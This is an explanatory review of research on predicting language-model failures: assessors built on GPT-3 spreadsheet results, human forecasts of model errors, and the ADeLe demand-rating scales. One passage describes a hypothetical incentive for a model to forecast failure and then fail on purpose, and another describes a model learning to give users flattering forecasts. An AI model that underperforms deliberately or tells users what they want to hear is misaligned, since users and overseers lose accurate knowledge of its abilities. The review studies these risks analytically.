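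The third forecast uses each agent's average result on the training tasks and ignores the features of the new task. This is the agent's base rate, so it is the right baseline for judging the instance features. C5.0 lowers the Brier score from that baseline by 16% with all the features and by about 12% with the three relevant ones. The agent's average accounts for 72% of the total improvement from 0.248 to 0.148, and information about the task accounts for the other 28%.

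In their 2026 journal article, Zhou and colleagues cite the score of about 0.15 as evidence that a small set of relevant features can make an effective predictor. This overstates the features' contribution, because the agents' averages had already lowered the score to 0.176.

The features appear to help more in the plain error rates that Burnell and colleagues report. Forecasts from each agent's average were wrong 33.6% of the time, compared with 19.7% for C5.0 with all the features. Part of this gap probably comes from how the averages were turned into yes-or-no predictions. The forecast from the overall average was wrong 48.0% of the time, although always predicting success would have been wrong only 45.3% of the time. The predictions seem to have been drawn at random, with the average as the probability of success. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks, random draws are wrong 32%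 of the time, while always predicting success is wrong 20% of the time. The Brier score avoids this problem by scoring the probability itself.

The 16% could understate or overstate how useful the features are. It may be too low because most rewards were between 20 and 35 units away, which left little variation in distance for the predictor to use. It may be too high if results for the same task appeared in both the training and test data, which is unclear from the paper. In that case, C5.0 was trained on other agents' results for the same tasks it was tested on, and a task's features may have partly served to identify it.

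The figure is also an average across 68 agents. Two of them, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates but differed greatly in how regular their failures were, so the features presumably help much more with some agents than with others.

Burnell and colleagues also suggested using the predictor to plan further tests. The agent y.yang had never faced certain combinations of reward size and distance. The predictor forecast almost certain success for some of these and gave borderline forecasts for others. They recommended focusing tests on the borderline combinations.

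### GPT-3 and the spreadsheet

Data wrangling is the tedious work of putting messy data into a consistent format. Someone might want to convert a spreadsheet column of dates from different time zones and in different formats to a single zone and format. They do a row or more by hand as examples, and a language model fills in the rest. In earlier tests that Zhou and colleagues cite, Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, got 56% of answers right with one example, 68% with four and almost 90% with ten.

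Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict which rows of data GPT-3 Davinci would get wrong before paying to run it, which at the time cost six cents per 750 words. They gathered results on 119 tasks involving dates, names, phone numbers and other everyday data. About 146,000 results came from four sizes of GPT-3, with up to ten examples per prompt. Another 86,000 came from 22 Google models called BIG-G, with up to three examples per prompt. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target text exactly.

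The same instance appeared many times in these data, with different models and different numbers of examples. Zhou and colleagues put all results for each instance in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the assessor could have been trained on one model's failure on a date and then scored on predicting another model's failure on the same date.

Their assessor was a random forest that combined the forecasts of 100 decision trees. For each prompt, it received the model's identity, family and number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and the number of examples in the prompt. It also received 54 yes-or-no features for each piece of text, such as whether the text contained a digit or started with one. A prompt with two examples has five pieces of text (two inputs, two outputs and the new input), so it produces 270 of these features. They describe how the text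 looks, and the assessor did not need to work out the correct conversion.

Zhou and colleagues compared its forecasts with each GPT-3 model's own confidence, meaning the probability the model assigned to its output. The base-rate scores and the final column in the table below are calculated from the average accuracies in the paper.

| GPT-3 model | Average accuracy | Brier score of base-rate forecast | Brier score of assessor | Brier score of model's own confidence | Assessor's improvement on base rate |
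|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada (350 million parameters) | 52.4% | 0.249 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 42% |
| Babbage (1.3 billion) | 58.0% | 0.244 | 0.141 | 0.116 | 42% |
| Curie (6.7 billion) | 62.5% | 0.234 | 0.130 | 0.108 | 45% |
| Davinci (175 billion) | 68.9% | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.096 | 42% |

The models' own confidence was slightly better in every case, but it is available only after the model has run. In their abstract, Zhou and colleagues call the assessor comparable to the language model in both accuracy and calibration. The accuracy claim holds up reasonably well, since the AUROC across the four models was 0.916 for the assessor and 0.929 for the models' own confidence. The calibration claim is harder to accept, because miscalibration added 0.024 to the assessor's Brier score and only 0.005 to that of the models.

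Miscalibration is often fixable, and the paper suggests adjusting the assessor's probabilities after training. A perfect adjustment would lower the assessor's score for Ada to about 0.111, better than the 0.122 from Ada's own confidence. For Davinci, it would lower the score to about 0.099, still slightly worse than the 0.096 from Davinci's own confidence.

The assessor's scores fall steadily from Ada to Davinci, mostly because the larger models are more accurate rather than more predictable. The base-rate score falls too, and the assessor's improvement on it stays between 42% and 45%. The improvement from using the models' own confidence grows slightly, from 51% over the base rate for Ada to 55% for Davinci.

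Even the base rate is a rather weak baseline here, because accuracy depended heavily on the number of examples in the prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy across the different numbers of examples was about 25 percentage points for Davinci and only slightly less for the others. A forecaster who knew just the model and the number of examples could use the average accuracy for that combination. If every number of examples was equally common, this forecaster's expected Brier score would be the base-rate score minus the variance of those averages, which is roughly 0.214 − 0.25², or about 0.15, for Davinci and about 0.20 for Ada. The assessor beats these rough figures by about 17% for Davinci and 26% for Ada.

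Here too, much of the assessor's success came from information about which system was being used and how. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's identity or its size from the inputs, the Brier score worsened from about 0.13 to about 0.17. Information about the model's family made little difference, which they suggest may be because the models tend to get the same instances right.

The BIG-G models were harder to forecast. For the largest, which had 128 billion parameters and an average accuracy of 57.4%, the assessor scored 0.164, about a third better than the base rate. The experiments did not show whether GPT-3 was more predictable or the assessor had simply seen more of its results. The available logs did not include BIG-G's own confidence, so the assessor could not be compared with it.

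All the test prompts came from the same collection of tasks as the training prompts, and the 54 features were specific to data wrangling. The study therefore does not show how well such an assessor would work on an unfamiliar kind of task. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) tested assessors on later OpenAI models and found that they did worse on data unlike their training data.

### Rejecting prompts before running the model

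To show how an assessor could save money, Zhou and colleagues applied a reject rule to the GPT-3 test results. The rule withheld a prompt whenever the assessor gave the model less than a 1% chance of success. Per 100 prompts, the outcome was:

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20.6 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Accepted | 24.2 | 54.3 | 78.5 |
| All prompts | 44.8 | 55.2 | 100 |

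The rule rejected 46% of the failures and about 1.6% of the correct answers (the paper says 1.5%). This raised the success rate from 55.2% on all prompts to 69.2% on the roughly 79% that remained. These figures are based on the paper's counts, which don't quite match its other numbers. The counts add up to 24,825 prompts, but the text gives 24,604, and the paper reports an average accuracy of 60.4% for the four models rather than 55.2%.

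The assessor was also poorly calibrated at the low end. It gave every rejected prompt less than a 1% chance of success, yet the models would have answered 4.2% of these prompts correctly. This did little harm in practice, since the models would have failed on almost all of them.

Zhou and colleagues estimate that the rule saves 21.7% of the prompts and about the same share of the computing. The computing estimate is probably too high. Davinci has about 95% of the four models' combined parameters, so the saving depends almost entirely on how many of its prompts the rule rejected, which the paper does not report. The smaller models failed more often and probably accounted for more of the rejections, but skipping them saves very little computing. Running the assessor takes almost no computing, since each forecast needs fewer than 1,500 simple comparisons.

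The right threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct answer is worth v, a query costs c and the chance of success is p. If a wrong answer does no harm, running the model is worthwhile when p·v is greater than c, so the threshold is c/v. A threshold of 1% suits someone who values a correct answer at 100 times the cost of a query.

If a wrong answer causes damage d, running the model is worthwhile only when

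p·v − (1 − p)·d > c, or equivalently p > (c + d)/(v + d).

If the query cost stays the same but a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold rises from 1% to 50.5%. A user whose spreadsheet feeds straight into a payroll might want it even higher. That user would need reliable forecasts in the middle of the range and above, but Zhou and colleagues report results for the reject rule only at 1%.

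## How well people and models foresee a model's failures

The GPT-3 assessor could forecast failures only because researchers had already marked many answers. Users have no such records, but they have a sense of which questions are hard and may naturally expect a model to fail on those. In a *Nature* study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested whether that expectation is correct and whether people act on it.

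The paper opens with the example of addition. Early language models could not add 20 and 183, and everyone knew it, so nobody relied on them for sums. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and people started using them as calculators. These models might still fail on "Add 3913 and 92" but get it right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =", which made their failures harder to foresee.

### Errors on easy questions

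Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models dating from 2020 to 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the open research project BigScience. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text, while others were "shaped-up" models, trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback. The researchers asked the models questions from five domains, wording each question 15 ways, and collected about 4.2 million answers.

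| Domain | Questions | Task | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | Number of carries |
| Anagrams | 1,570 | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters |
| Geography | 2,341 | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | How little known the given city is |
| Science | 1,544 | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human ratings |
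| Transformations | 730 | Edit or reformat information, such as an agenda or a list of drugs | Length of the text and amount of change needed |

A first human study put these measures on a common scale, the percentage of average people whom participants would expect to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, "ngiotuq" 50 and a 16-letter anagram 97.

Every model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose, and the correlations were high except for the BLOOM models on addition. A person's sense of what humans find hard therefore helps predict where a model will fail.

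But the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest difficulty level, after the science scores were adjusted for guessing. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. It came close to perfect on the easier questions only in science.

Even when a model's accuracy falls sharply with difficulty, knowing how hard a question is may not help a user much. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 70% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A forecaster who knows each question's difficulty gets a Brier score of 0.21, hardly better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. If the model instead got 95% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones right, the same forecaster would score about 0.05. A user could safely stop checking the easy answers only in the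 second case.

Zhou and colleagues use "difficulty concordance" to measure how sharply a model goes from success to failure as tasks get harder. It is highest when a model succeeds on everything up to a certain difficulty and fails on everything beyond it. The shaped-up models were more accurate than the raw ones, but their correct answers were less concordant with human difficulty.

### Accepting wrong answers

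In a second human study, participants marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. "Avoidant" covers refusals, hedging and text that does not answer the question. In the terms of Predictable AI, the participants were reactive predictors.

The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. Zhou and colleagues found very few ranges of difficulty in which people made this mistake rarely enough to count as safe. The exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are simple to check because anyone can compare the letters of "quoting" with those of "ngiotuq".

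People could recognise hard questions, but they did not reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though the models made more errors. Someone who cannot check a 60-digit sum could still reject the answer because models often get long sums wrong. Zhou and colleagues (2026) conclude that the errors are predictable but that people fail to use this predictability.

That may be slightly unfair to the participants, most of whom were not experts. A pocket calculator is as accurate on long sums as on short ones, so a person who did not know the model's record had little reason to expect more errors on longer sums. People might predict errors better if they first saw how a model's error rate rises with difficulty.

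Neither human study asked people to forecast a model's success before they saw its answer, but a web game by the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (2023), does. Players see a question and enter the probability that GPT-4 answers it correctly. The first question asks for the capital of France, and the game shows the correct answer, Paris, below it, so players don't need to know the subject and can concentrate on what GPT-4 can do. At the end they find out how well calibrated they were, which Carlini considers as important as learning about the model.

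Carlini made the game because he suspected that most people who spoke confidently about the limits of language models did not know what current ones could do. The game is a demonstration rather than an experiment, since its players choose to take part and may know more about AI than most people. Carlini also warns that the questions concern GPT-4 as it was at launch and that newer models probably behave differently. What people learn about a model's weaknesses from experience can likewise become obsolete when a new version is released.

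### Expecting AI to find the same things hard

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) ran a controlled test of such forecasts using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. Each problem's difficulty was the share of adults in an online sample who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It failed on about one problem in five whether people found the problem easy or hard, so human difficulty was almost useless for predicting its errors.

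Participants nevertheless relied on difficulty to predict success. Each tried ten problems and then estimated the chance that another solver had got each one right, with a small payment for accuracy. The solver was ChatGPT for 911 participants and a randomly chosen person for 222. Estimates for ChatGPT fell from about 90% on the easiest problems to 65% on the hardest, while estimates for a person fell from about 85% to 30%. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term "human projection" for people's assumption that whatever makes a task hard for a person also makes it hard for an AI system.

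This result seems to contradict the *Nature* study, in which human difficulty did predict success. The model is unlikely to be the reason, because both studies included a version of GPT-3.5. The tasks differed more. This study used school mathematics problems with four or five possible answers, which cover a much narrower range of difficulty than the *Nature* study's sums with up to 100 digits and graduate-level science questions. Human difficulty seems to be a useful guide in some domains but not others, and a user may have no way of knowing in advance which ones.

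People checking answers in the *Nature* study made too little use of difficulty, although it was a useful cue. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments made the opposite mistake, relying on difficulty to forecast ChatGPT's results in mathematics even though it was not a useful cue there. In their 2026 article, Zhou and colleagues write that these experiments reinforce the finding that ordinary users are poor at using difficulty. However, advice to pay more attention to difficulty would have helped with the first task and done harm with the second.

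In the article, people's forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.25, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. A person who answered 50% every time would also score 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about the individual problems could match the calibrated predictor's better score by always forecasting ChatGPT's average success rate of 82%, which gives 0.82 × 0.18, or about 0.15.

The participants' mean forecast for ChatGPT was 80%, close to that average, and anyone who had forecast 80% for every problem would also have scored about 0.15. The article does not specify whether the 0.25 refers to these forecasts. If it does, people lost accuracy by varying their forecasts in ways that had little to do with ChatGPT's actual results.

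Human projection, which the article blames for the poor forecasts, can explain only a small part of the gap in Brier score. When forecasts are unrelated to outcomes, their variance adds directly to the score. Difficulty accounted for about 12% of the variation in the forecasts for ChatGPT, so projection would explain roughly 0.01 of the 0.10 gap. Differences in participants' general optimism mattered more, and adding them to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained from about 12% to 44%.

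### What people infer from a single result

Projection also affects what people learn from watching a system work. In an invented example, someone thinks an AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak. They believe a strong system solves 98% of easy problems and 70% of hard ones, while a weak system solves 80% and 20%. They then see one result and update by Bayes' rule. The middle column gives their new probability that the system is strong. The last column gives the probability they should reach if difficulty made no difference, with a strong system solving 90% of all problems and a weak one 60%.

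| Result observed | If human difficulty matters | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 20% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 27% | 20% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 60% |
| Success on a hard problem | 78% | 60% |

Weak human solvers are much more likely than strong ones to fail easy problems and much less likely to solve hard ones, so it makes sense to be alarmed when a person fails an easy problem and impressed when they solve a hard one. If an AI system's errors are unrelated to how difficult people find a problem, the same reasoning leads to too much distrust after the system fails an easy problem and too much trust after it solves a hard one.

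Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with about 800 participants. Each gave a forecast for ChatGPT on a hard problem, saw its result on a different problem and then revised the forecast. The regression results imply that a success on a hard problem raised forecasts by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both effects are in the direction projection predicts, but the effect of failures is modest and hardly supports the 2026 article's statement that a single slip on an "easy" question makes people distrust the system.

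Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, who found that people used a model's performance in mathematics to predict its performance in physics, but not its performance in literature. Those predictions could be inaccurate, especially for larger models.

### Choosing when to use the AI

A second online experiment tested whether more experience corrects these mistakes. In it, 117 participants made 60 choices between giving a mathematics problem to a person and giving it to an AI system, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Half the problems were labeled blue and half green. People solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI system.

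At the end, participants chose a solver for ten more problems of each colour. On average, the best policy would solve 14.4 of the 20, AI alone would solve 13.2, and people alone would solve 10.1. In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who projects human difficulty never settles on the best policy. Once AI does better than people on green problems, this person infers that AI has more ability overall and must do better on blue ones too.

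For about half the participants, the AI system had a name, its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, and the instructions described it in the active voice. The others were given a neutral "black box". In the human-like version, 34% of participants ended up using AI for everything and 55% chose the best policy. In the black-box version, 15% used AI for everything and 73% chose the best policy. Making the system seem less human apparently helped people notice that its success did not depend on how hard a task is for humans.

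Most participants found the best mix in both versions, although the 2026 article describes them as handing every task to the AI or refusing to delegate anything. Those who used AI for everything lost only 1.2 correct answers out of 14.4. They would lose more if the AI's weak spot were worse, and many users never get immediate feedback on 60 results.

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field test with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. The researchers used real conversations to assemble pairs of answers that parents rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be useless but understandable, while advice on brands of baby food would be useless and strange.

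About 450 current or expectant parents saw the more reasonable errors, and about 450 others saw the stranger ones. The strange errors reduced people's belief in Dewey's performance by 80% more than the reasonable errors did, and their trust by 75% more. When people could choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who saw strange errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable errors. Only 1.3% of the strange-error group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the reasonable-error group (about 15) then used Dewey, so the choice of link is firmer evidence. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, which gave highly useful answers most of the time, so the strange errors probably left people with a less accurate view of it.

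### Asking the model itself

Users could rely on a model's own confidence instead of guessing when it will fail. On data wrangling, GPT-3's confidence predicted its performance slightly better than the assessor did. Zhou and colleagues (2026) still prefer an outside predictor because of cost, limited evidence and conflicting goals. Small doubts about each step also add up over a long task. If a task requires 100 independent steps and an agent is rightly 99% sure of each, it will finish the task only about 37% of the time.

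Rewarding a system both for solving tasks and for accurately forecasting its own success can make the two goals conflict. Suppose a system earns one point for solving a task and loses *k* times the Brier score of its forecast. If its chance of success is 60%, an honest attempt with an honest forecast earns 0.6 − 0.24*k* points on average. The system could instead forecast certain failure and fail on purpose, which earns zero. When *k* is above 2.5, deliberate failure scores higher. An outside assessor cannot do this because it does not control the outcome. A low enough weight on the forecast removes the incentive, so the conflict is a training design problem and does not prove that self-prediction cannot work.

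Zhou and colleagues also mention a possible feedback loop between a model and its user, which other researchers have linked to deception and manipulation. For example, a system that learns from users' approval might come to give the forecasts they like to hear.

A model can also signal likely failure by declining to answer, so the *Nature* study offers some indirect evidence on self-prediction. The raw models often avoided questions, but mostly by producing text that could not count as an answer, which isn't evidence that they could predict their failures. When shaped-up models avoided a question, they were more likely to say that they did not know. But they avoided questions much less often, with GPT-4 almost never doing so, and mostly gave wrong answers instead.

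If the models had detected when they were likely to fail and acted on it, they would have declined more often as questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues found only weak correlations between difficulty and declining, and only in a few cases, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, geography and science. The models may still have had some internal sign of likely failure but answered anyway, because developers had usually penalised answers that hedged or looked uncertain.

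More wrong answers also do not necessarily make each answer less trustworthy. Take two invented models, each facing 100 questions:

| | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Correct share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 | 50 | 20 | 60% |
| Newer model | 60 | 2 | 38 | 61% |

Zhou and colleagues measure wrong answers as a share of all questions that a model does not get right. This share is 95% for the newer model and 29% for the older one. However, the answers the two models give are about equally likely to be correct, and the newer model gives twice as many correct ones. The newer model is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good, which may well be the case in medicine but probably isn't in brainstorming.

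The study does not show whether the same pattern holds for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues excluded models that use elaborate reasoning techniques or external tools, and they note that such models may behave differently. A model that can pass a sum to a calculator, for example, should not fail on 3913 + 92. The finding about people may hold for longer, because more capable models will take on work that is harder for their users to check. The mismatch in difficulty may also extend to agents. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, who observed that AI agents often fail at tasks people find simple and have less trouble with some that people find demanding.

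Forecasts are also useful for deciding how long to let a reasoning model run. In their 2026 article, Zhou and colleagues ask why anyone should pay for 100 seconds of reasoning if five would be enough, or for any if the model is going to fail. A confidence estimate that comes with the finished answer is too late to help with that decision.

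## Forecasting success from the demands of a task

Human difficulty predicts a model's failures well in some subjects and is useless in others. The features that helped forecast GPT-3's spreadsheet errors, such as whether a text starts with a digit, are little help with a question about law. A predictor for general-purpose models needs features that apply to any question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed such features in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), scores each question on how much it demands of 18 general abilities and kinds of knowledge, and trains an assessor on those scores. The paper came out as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026.

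Researchers usually estimate abilities by comparing many test-takers. Item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same table of results. It can't estimate the difficulty of a question nobody has answered, and its estimates can shift when new models are added. The ADeLe Team cites two studies that used factor analysis, a related technique, to look for the abilities behind language models' benchmark results. One found three abilities and the other found one. ADeLe instead fixes its scales in advance, so a question's ratings depend only on its text, and the estimate of a model's abilities depends only on that model's answers.

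### The scales

Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as verbal comprehension, quantitative reasoning and "mind modelling" (working out what other people believe and want). Five cover knowledge of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences and of everyday facts. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks) and volume (which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer). A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

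Atypicality, volume and unguessability are included because a question can be hard or easy for reasons that have little to do with ability. For example, a model may have memorised a famous puzzle. Getting ten simple sums all right is harder than getting one right, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 to 5+. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed for a question at level *l* to be one that about one person in 10^(*l*−1) could answer, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. Their formal definition sets the level at the highest *l* for which a group of 10^*l* people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. They must mean the lowest *l*, because a larger group is always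 more likely to include someone who knows the answer. They used these numbers to guide the writing of the rubrics and did not test groups as large as 100,000 people.

The rubric for each scale describes the levels and gives three example questions for each level. For each scale, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reads the rubric and a new question, reasons step by step, and gives a whole-number rating from 0 to 5. This produces 289,944 ratings for the 16,108 questions in the ADeLe collection.

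The ratings help explain why average benchmark scores are poor predictors of performance on other tasks. One benchmark of civil service exam questions is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on most of the other scales. A model's average score on it is therefore weak evidence of how the model will do on logic problems that need no outside knowledge.

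### One question from ratings to forecast

The preprint gives the full ratings of three questions, one about a 58-year-old male patient, one about a Baron Todd and one about a population. Half of the scales are enough to show how they differ:

| Scale | Patient | Baron Todd | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied science (includes medicine) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural science | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | 0 | 3 | 1 |
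| Logical reasoning | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention and scanning | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Atypicality | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Volume | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Whether a model will get the patient question right depends on its abilities. In ADeLe, an ability is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. To estimate it for natural science, Zhou and colleagues keep only questions where no other demand is rated higher than natural science. They calculate the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. For Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B, 3,785 questions remain, and the estimated ability is 4.3.

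The ability of 4.3 is more stable than an average. The model gets 62% of those 3,785 questions right. If a tester included the 699 hardest ones 500 times each, the model's average would drop below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would its ability.

The patient question is at level 4 for natural science, and the model's curve for that demand puts its chance of success slightly above 50%. But that curve is based only on questions where no other demand is higher than natural science, and this question is at level 5 for applied science. The applied science curve does cover it, but gives the same estimate for every question at level 5, regardless of how much logic or reading is involved.

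To use all the ratings together, Zhou and colleagues train a random forest, the same kind of assessor as in the GPT-3 study, on the 19 numbers for each question and whether the model answered it correctly. Each decision tree sorts the patient question into a group of similar training questions. One tree might first check whether applied science is above 4 and then whether atypicality is above 2. If the model had answered 12 of the 30 training questions in that group correctly, the tree would forecast a 0.4 probability of success. (These branches and counts are invented.) The forest averages the forecasts of all its trees.

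The main results come from forests trained directly on the demand ratings, without the ability profiles as input. The ADeLe Team nevertheless describe the forecasts as the result of matching a model's abilities to a question's demands. In the preprint's example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0) because its second ability is too low. Because the forests don't use the ability profiles, accurate forecasts are only indirect evidence that those profiles explain why a model fails.

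### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, using 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. They compared it with two assessors that use the question's text. One is a random forest that uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. It averages these lists over the question, so it ignores word order. The other is Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model fine-tuned to predict success.

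For familiar tasks, they trained on nine tenths of the questions and tested on the rest, repeating this until every question had been in the test set. In the two harder tests, they held back whole tasks in one and whole benchmarks in the other. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Test questions | Measure | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
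|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| | ECE | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Unseen tasks | AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| | ECE | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.075 |
| Unseen benchmarks | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| | ECE | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, forecasts from the demand ratings rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model's do. They are better calibrated, but adjusting the fine-tuned model's probabilities after training might close much of that gap. The case for ADeLe is stronger on unseen benchmarks, where forecasts from word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. For GPT-4o, the embedding forecasts have an AUROC of 0.398, so they tend to rank its failures above its successes. The embedding-based predictor presumably learned which topics went with success on the training benchmarks, and those patterns did not hold elsewhere.

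Forecasts based on the demand ratings also lose accuracy on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that this is mainly because 20 benchmarks cover too few combinations of demands, and they expect better coverage to make these forecasts as accurate as those for familiar tasks. It is also possible that the 19 ratings miss something that makes an unfamiliar benchmark hard, in which case more questions of the same kinds would not help.

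The reported time to train and test the forest is four seconds per model, compared with 300 GPU hours for the fine-tuned Llama. This leaves out the ratings, which require GPT-4o to read and reason about each new question 18 times before anyone can forecast success on it. If the aim is to avoid wasting a query to a small, cheap model, the forecast will probably cost more than the query. Forecasting makes more sense before an expensive run, or when choosing among many models, because one set of ratings works for all of them.

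### What an AUROC near 0.8 is good for

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a user gives it only the half with the highest forecast chance of success. The figures below assume that the scores behind the forecasts follow two bell curves of equal width, one for successes and one for failures.

| AUROC | Success rate on the accepted half | Success rate on the rejected half |
|---|---|---|
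| 0.50 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 85% | 55% |
| 0.84 | 91% | 49% |

Forecasts with an AUROC of 0.84 cut the error rate on accepted answers from 30% to 9%, but the model would have got about half of the rejected questions right. A user who needed 99% of the accepted answers to be correct could accept only about 4% of the questions at that AUROC, and almost none at 0.75. These last two figures depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption. Forecasts of this quality can help someone decide which answers to check first or which questions to send to a stronger model, but they are not good enough to let a model work unchecked where mistakes have serious consequences.

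The AUROC may also overstate how well the forecasts separate similar questions, because the test mixes easy and hard benchmarks. If a model gets 95% of the questions right on one benchmark and 45% on another of the same size, forecasting each benchmark's average for all its questions would give an AUROC of 0.80, even though those forecasts couldn't separate any two questions from the same benchmark. A user whose questions all come from one field could therefore find the forecasts much less useful than they would expect from the AUROC.

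Zhou and colleagues treat the base-rate forecast as the natural baseline. On familiar tasks, the model's average on each task would be a tougher baseline, but their main results do not include it. Nobody has such an average for an unseen task, which is another reason to give more weight to the harder tests.

### Comparing models

On familiar tasks, the AUROC is highest for GPT-4o, at 0.882. It is 0.853 for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and close to 0.78 for the smallest models. The data don't support the idea that models become more predictable as they improve, or slightly less predictable once they start to reason.

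AUROC depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. Zhou and colleagues note that their collection has few questions hard enough to challenge o1 and few easy enough for the weakest models. Two of the weak models, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, also were not trained to follow instructions and often just repeated the prompt, a kind of failure that can't be predicted from a question's demands. Davinci-002 has the lowest AUROC (0.774) despite having 175 billion parameters.

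GPT-4o also rated the study's questions and was one of the two models that graded the answers. The researchers removed about 12% of the remaining questions because the two graders did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. This removed cases that were borderline for GPT-4o in particular, which may have made it look more predictable than the other models.

The order of the models also changes with the test. On unseen benchmarks, the AUROC is 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for o1, slightly below the 0.716 for a Llama model with one billion parameters. From unseen tasks to unseen benchmarks, the AUROC falls by more than 0.10 for five of the six reasoning models and by less than 0.06 for every other model.

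### How reliable the ratings are

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 50 questions for each scale, with three of them on each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled the rest by majority vote. The agreement between this consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index called r_WG, on which 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no more agreement than random ratings would give. (The results section of the preprint calls the same figure a Spearman correlation, which would measure only whether both put the questions in the same order.)

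The agreement of 0.86 is above the usual threshold of 0.7 for good agreement, but by the standard formula for six levels it still corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.9 levels. That gap is large because each level is meant to cut the number of people who can answer by a factor of ten. Agreement was lowest for applied science, at 0.75, or a typical gap of about 1.2 levels. The patient question was rated 5 but could easily have been rated 4. The human raters had also helped to write the paper, and outsiders with only the rubrics might agree less.

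Imprecise ratings do less damage to the forecasts than to the explanations. If GPT-4o consistently rates a certain kind of question too high, the forest learns to adjust for the inflated ratings. But this adjustment is specific to the rater. The preprint used one fixed version of GPT-4o, and anyone who switched to another model for the ratings would be wise to rate the training questions again and retrain the forest.

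Accurate forecasts do not seem to depend on these particular 18 scales either. According to the preprint, six of them predict about as well as all 18. Much of the predictive power comes from atypicality, volume and unguessability, three scales included to account for things other than ability. The ADeLe Team also write that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as someone trains a predictive model and picks the most relevant ones. This flexibility helps forecasting, but if quite different sets of scales forecast equally well, accurate forecasts can't show that ADeLe has found the abilities language models actually have.

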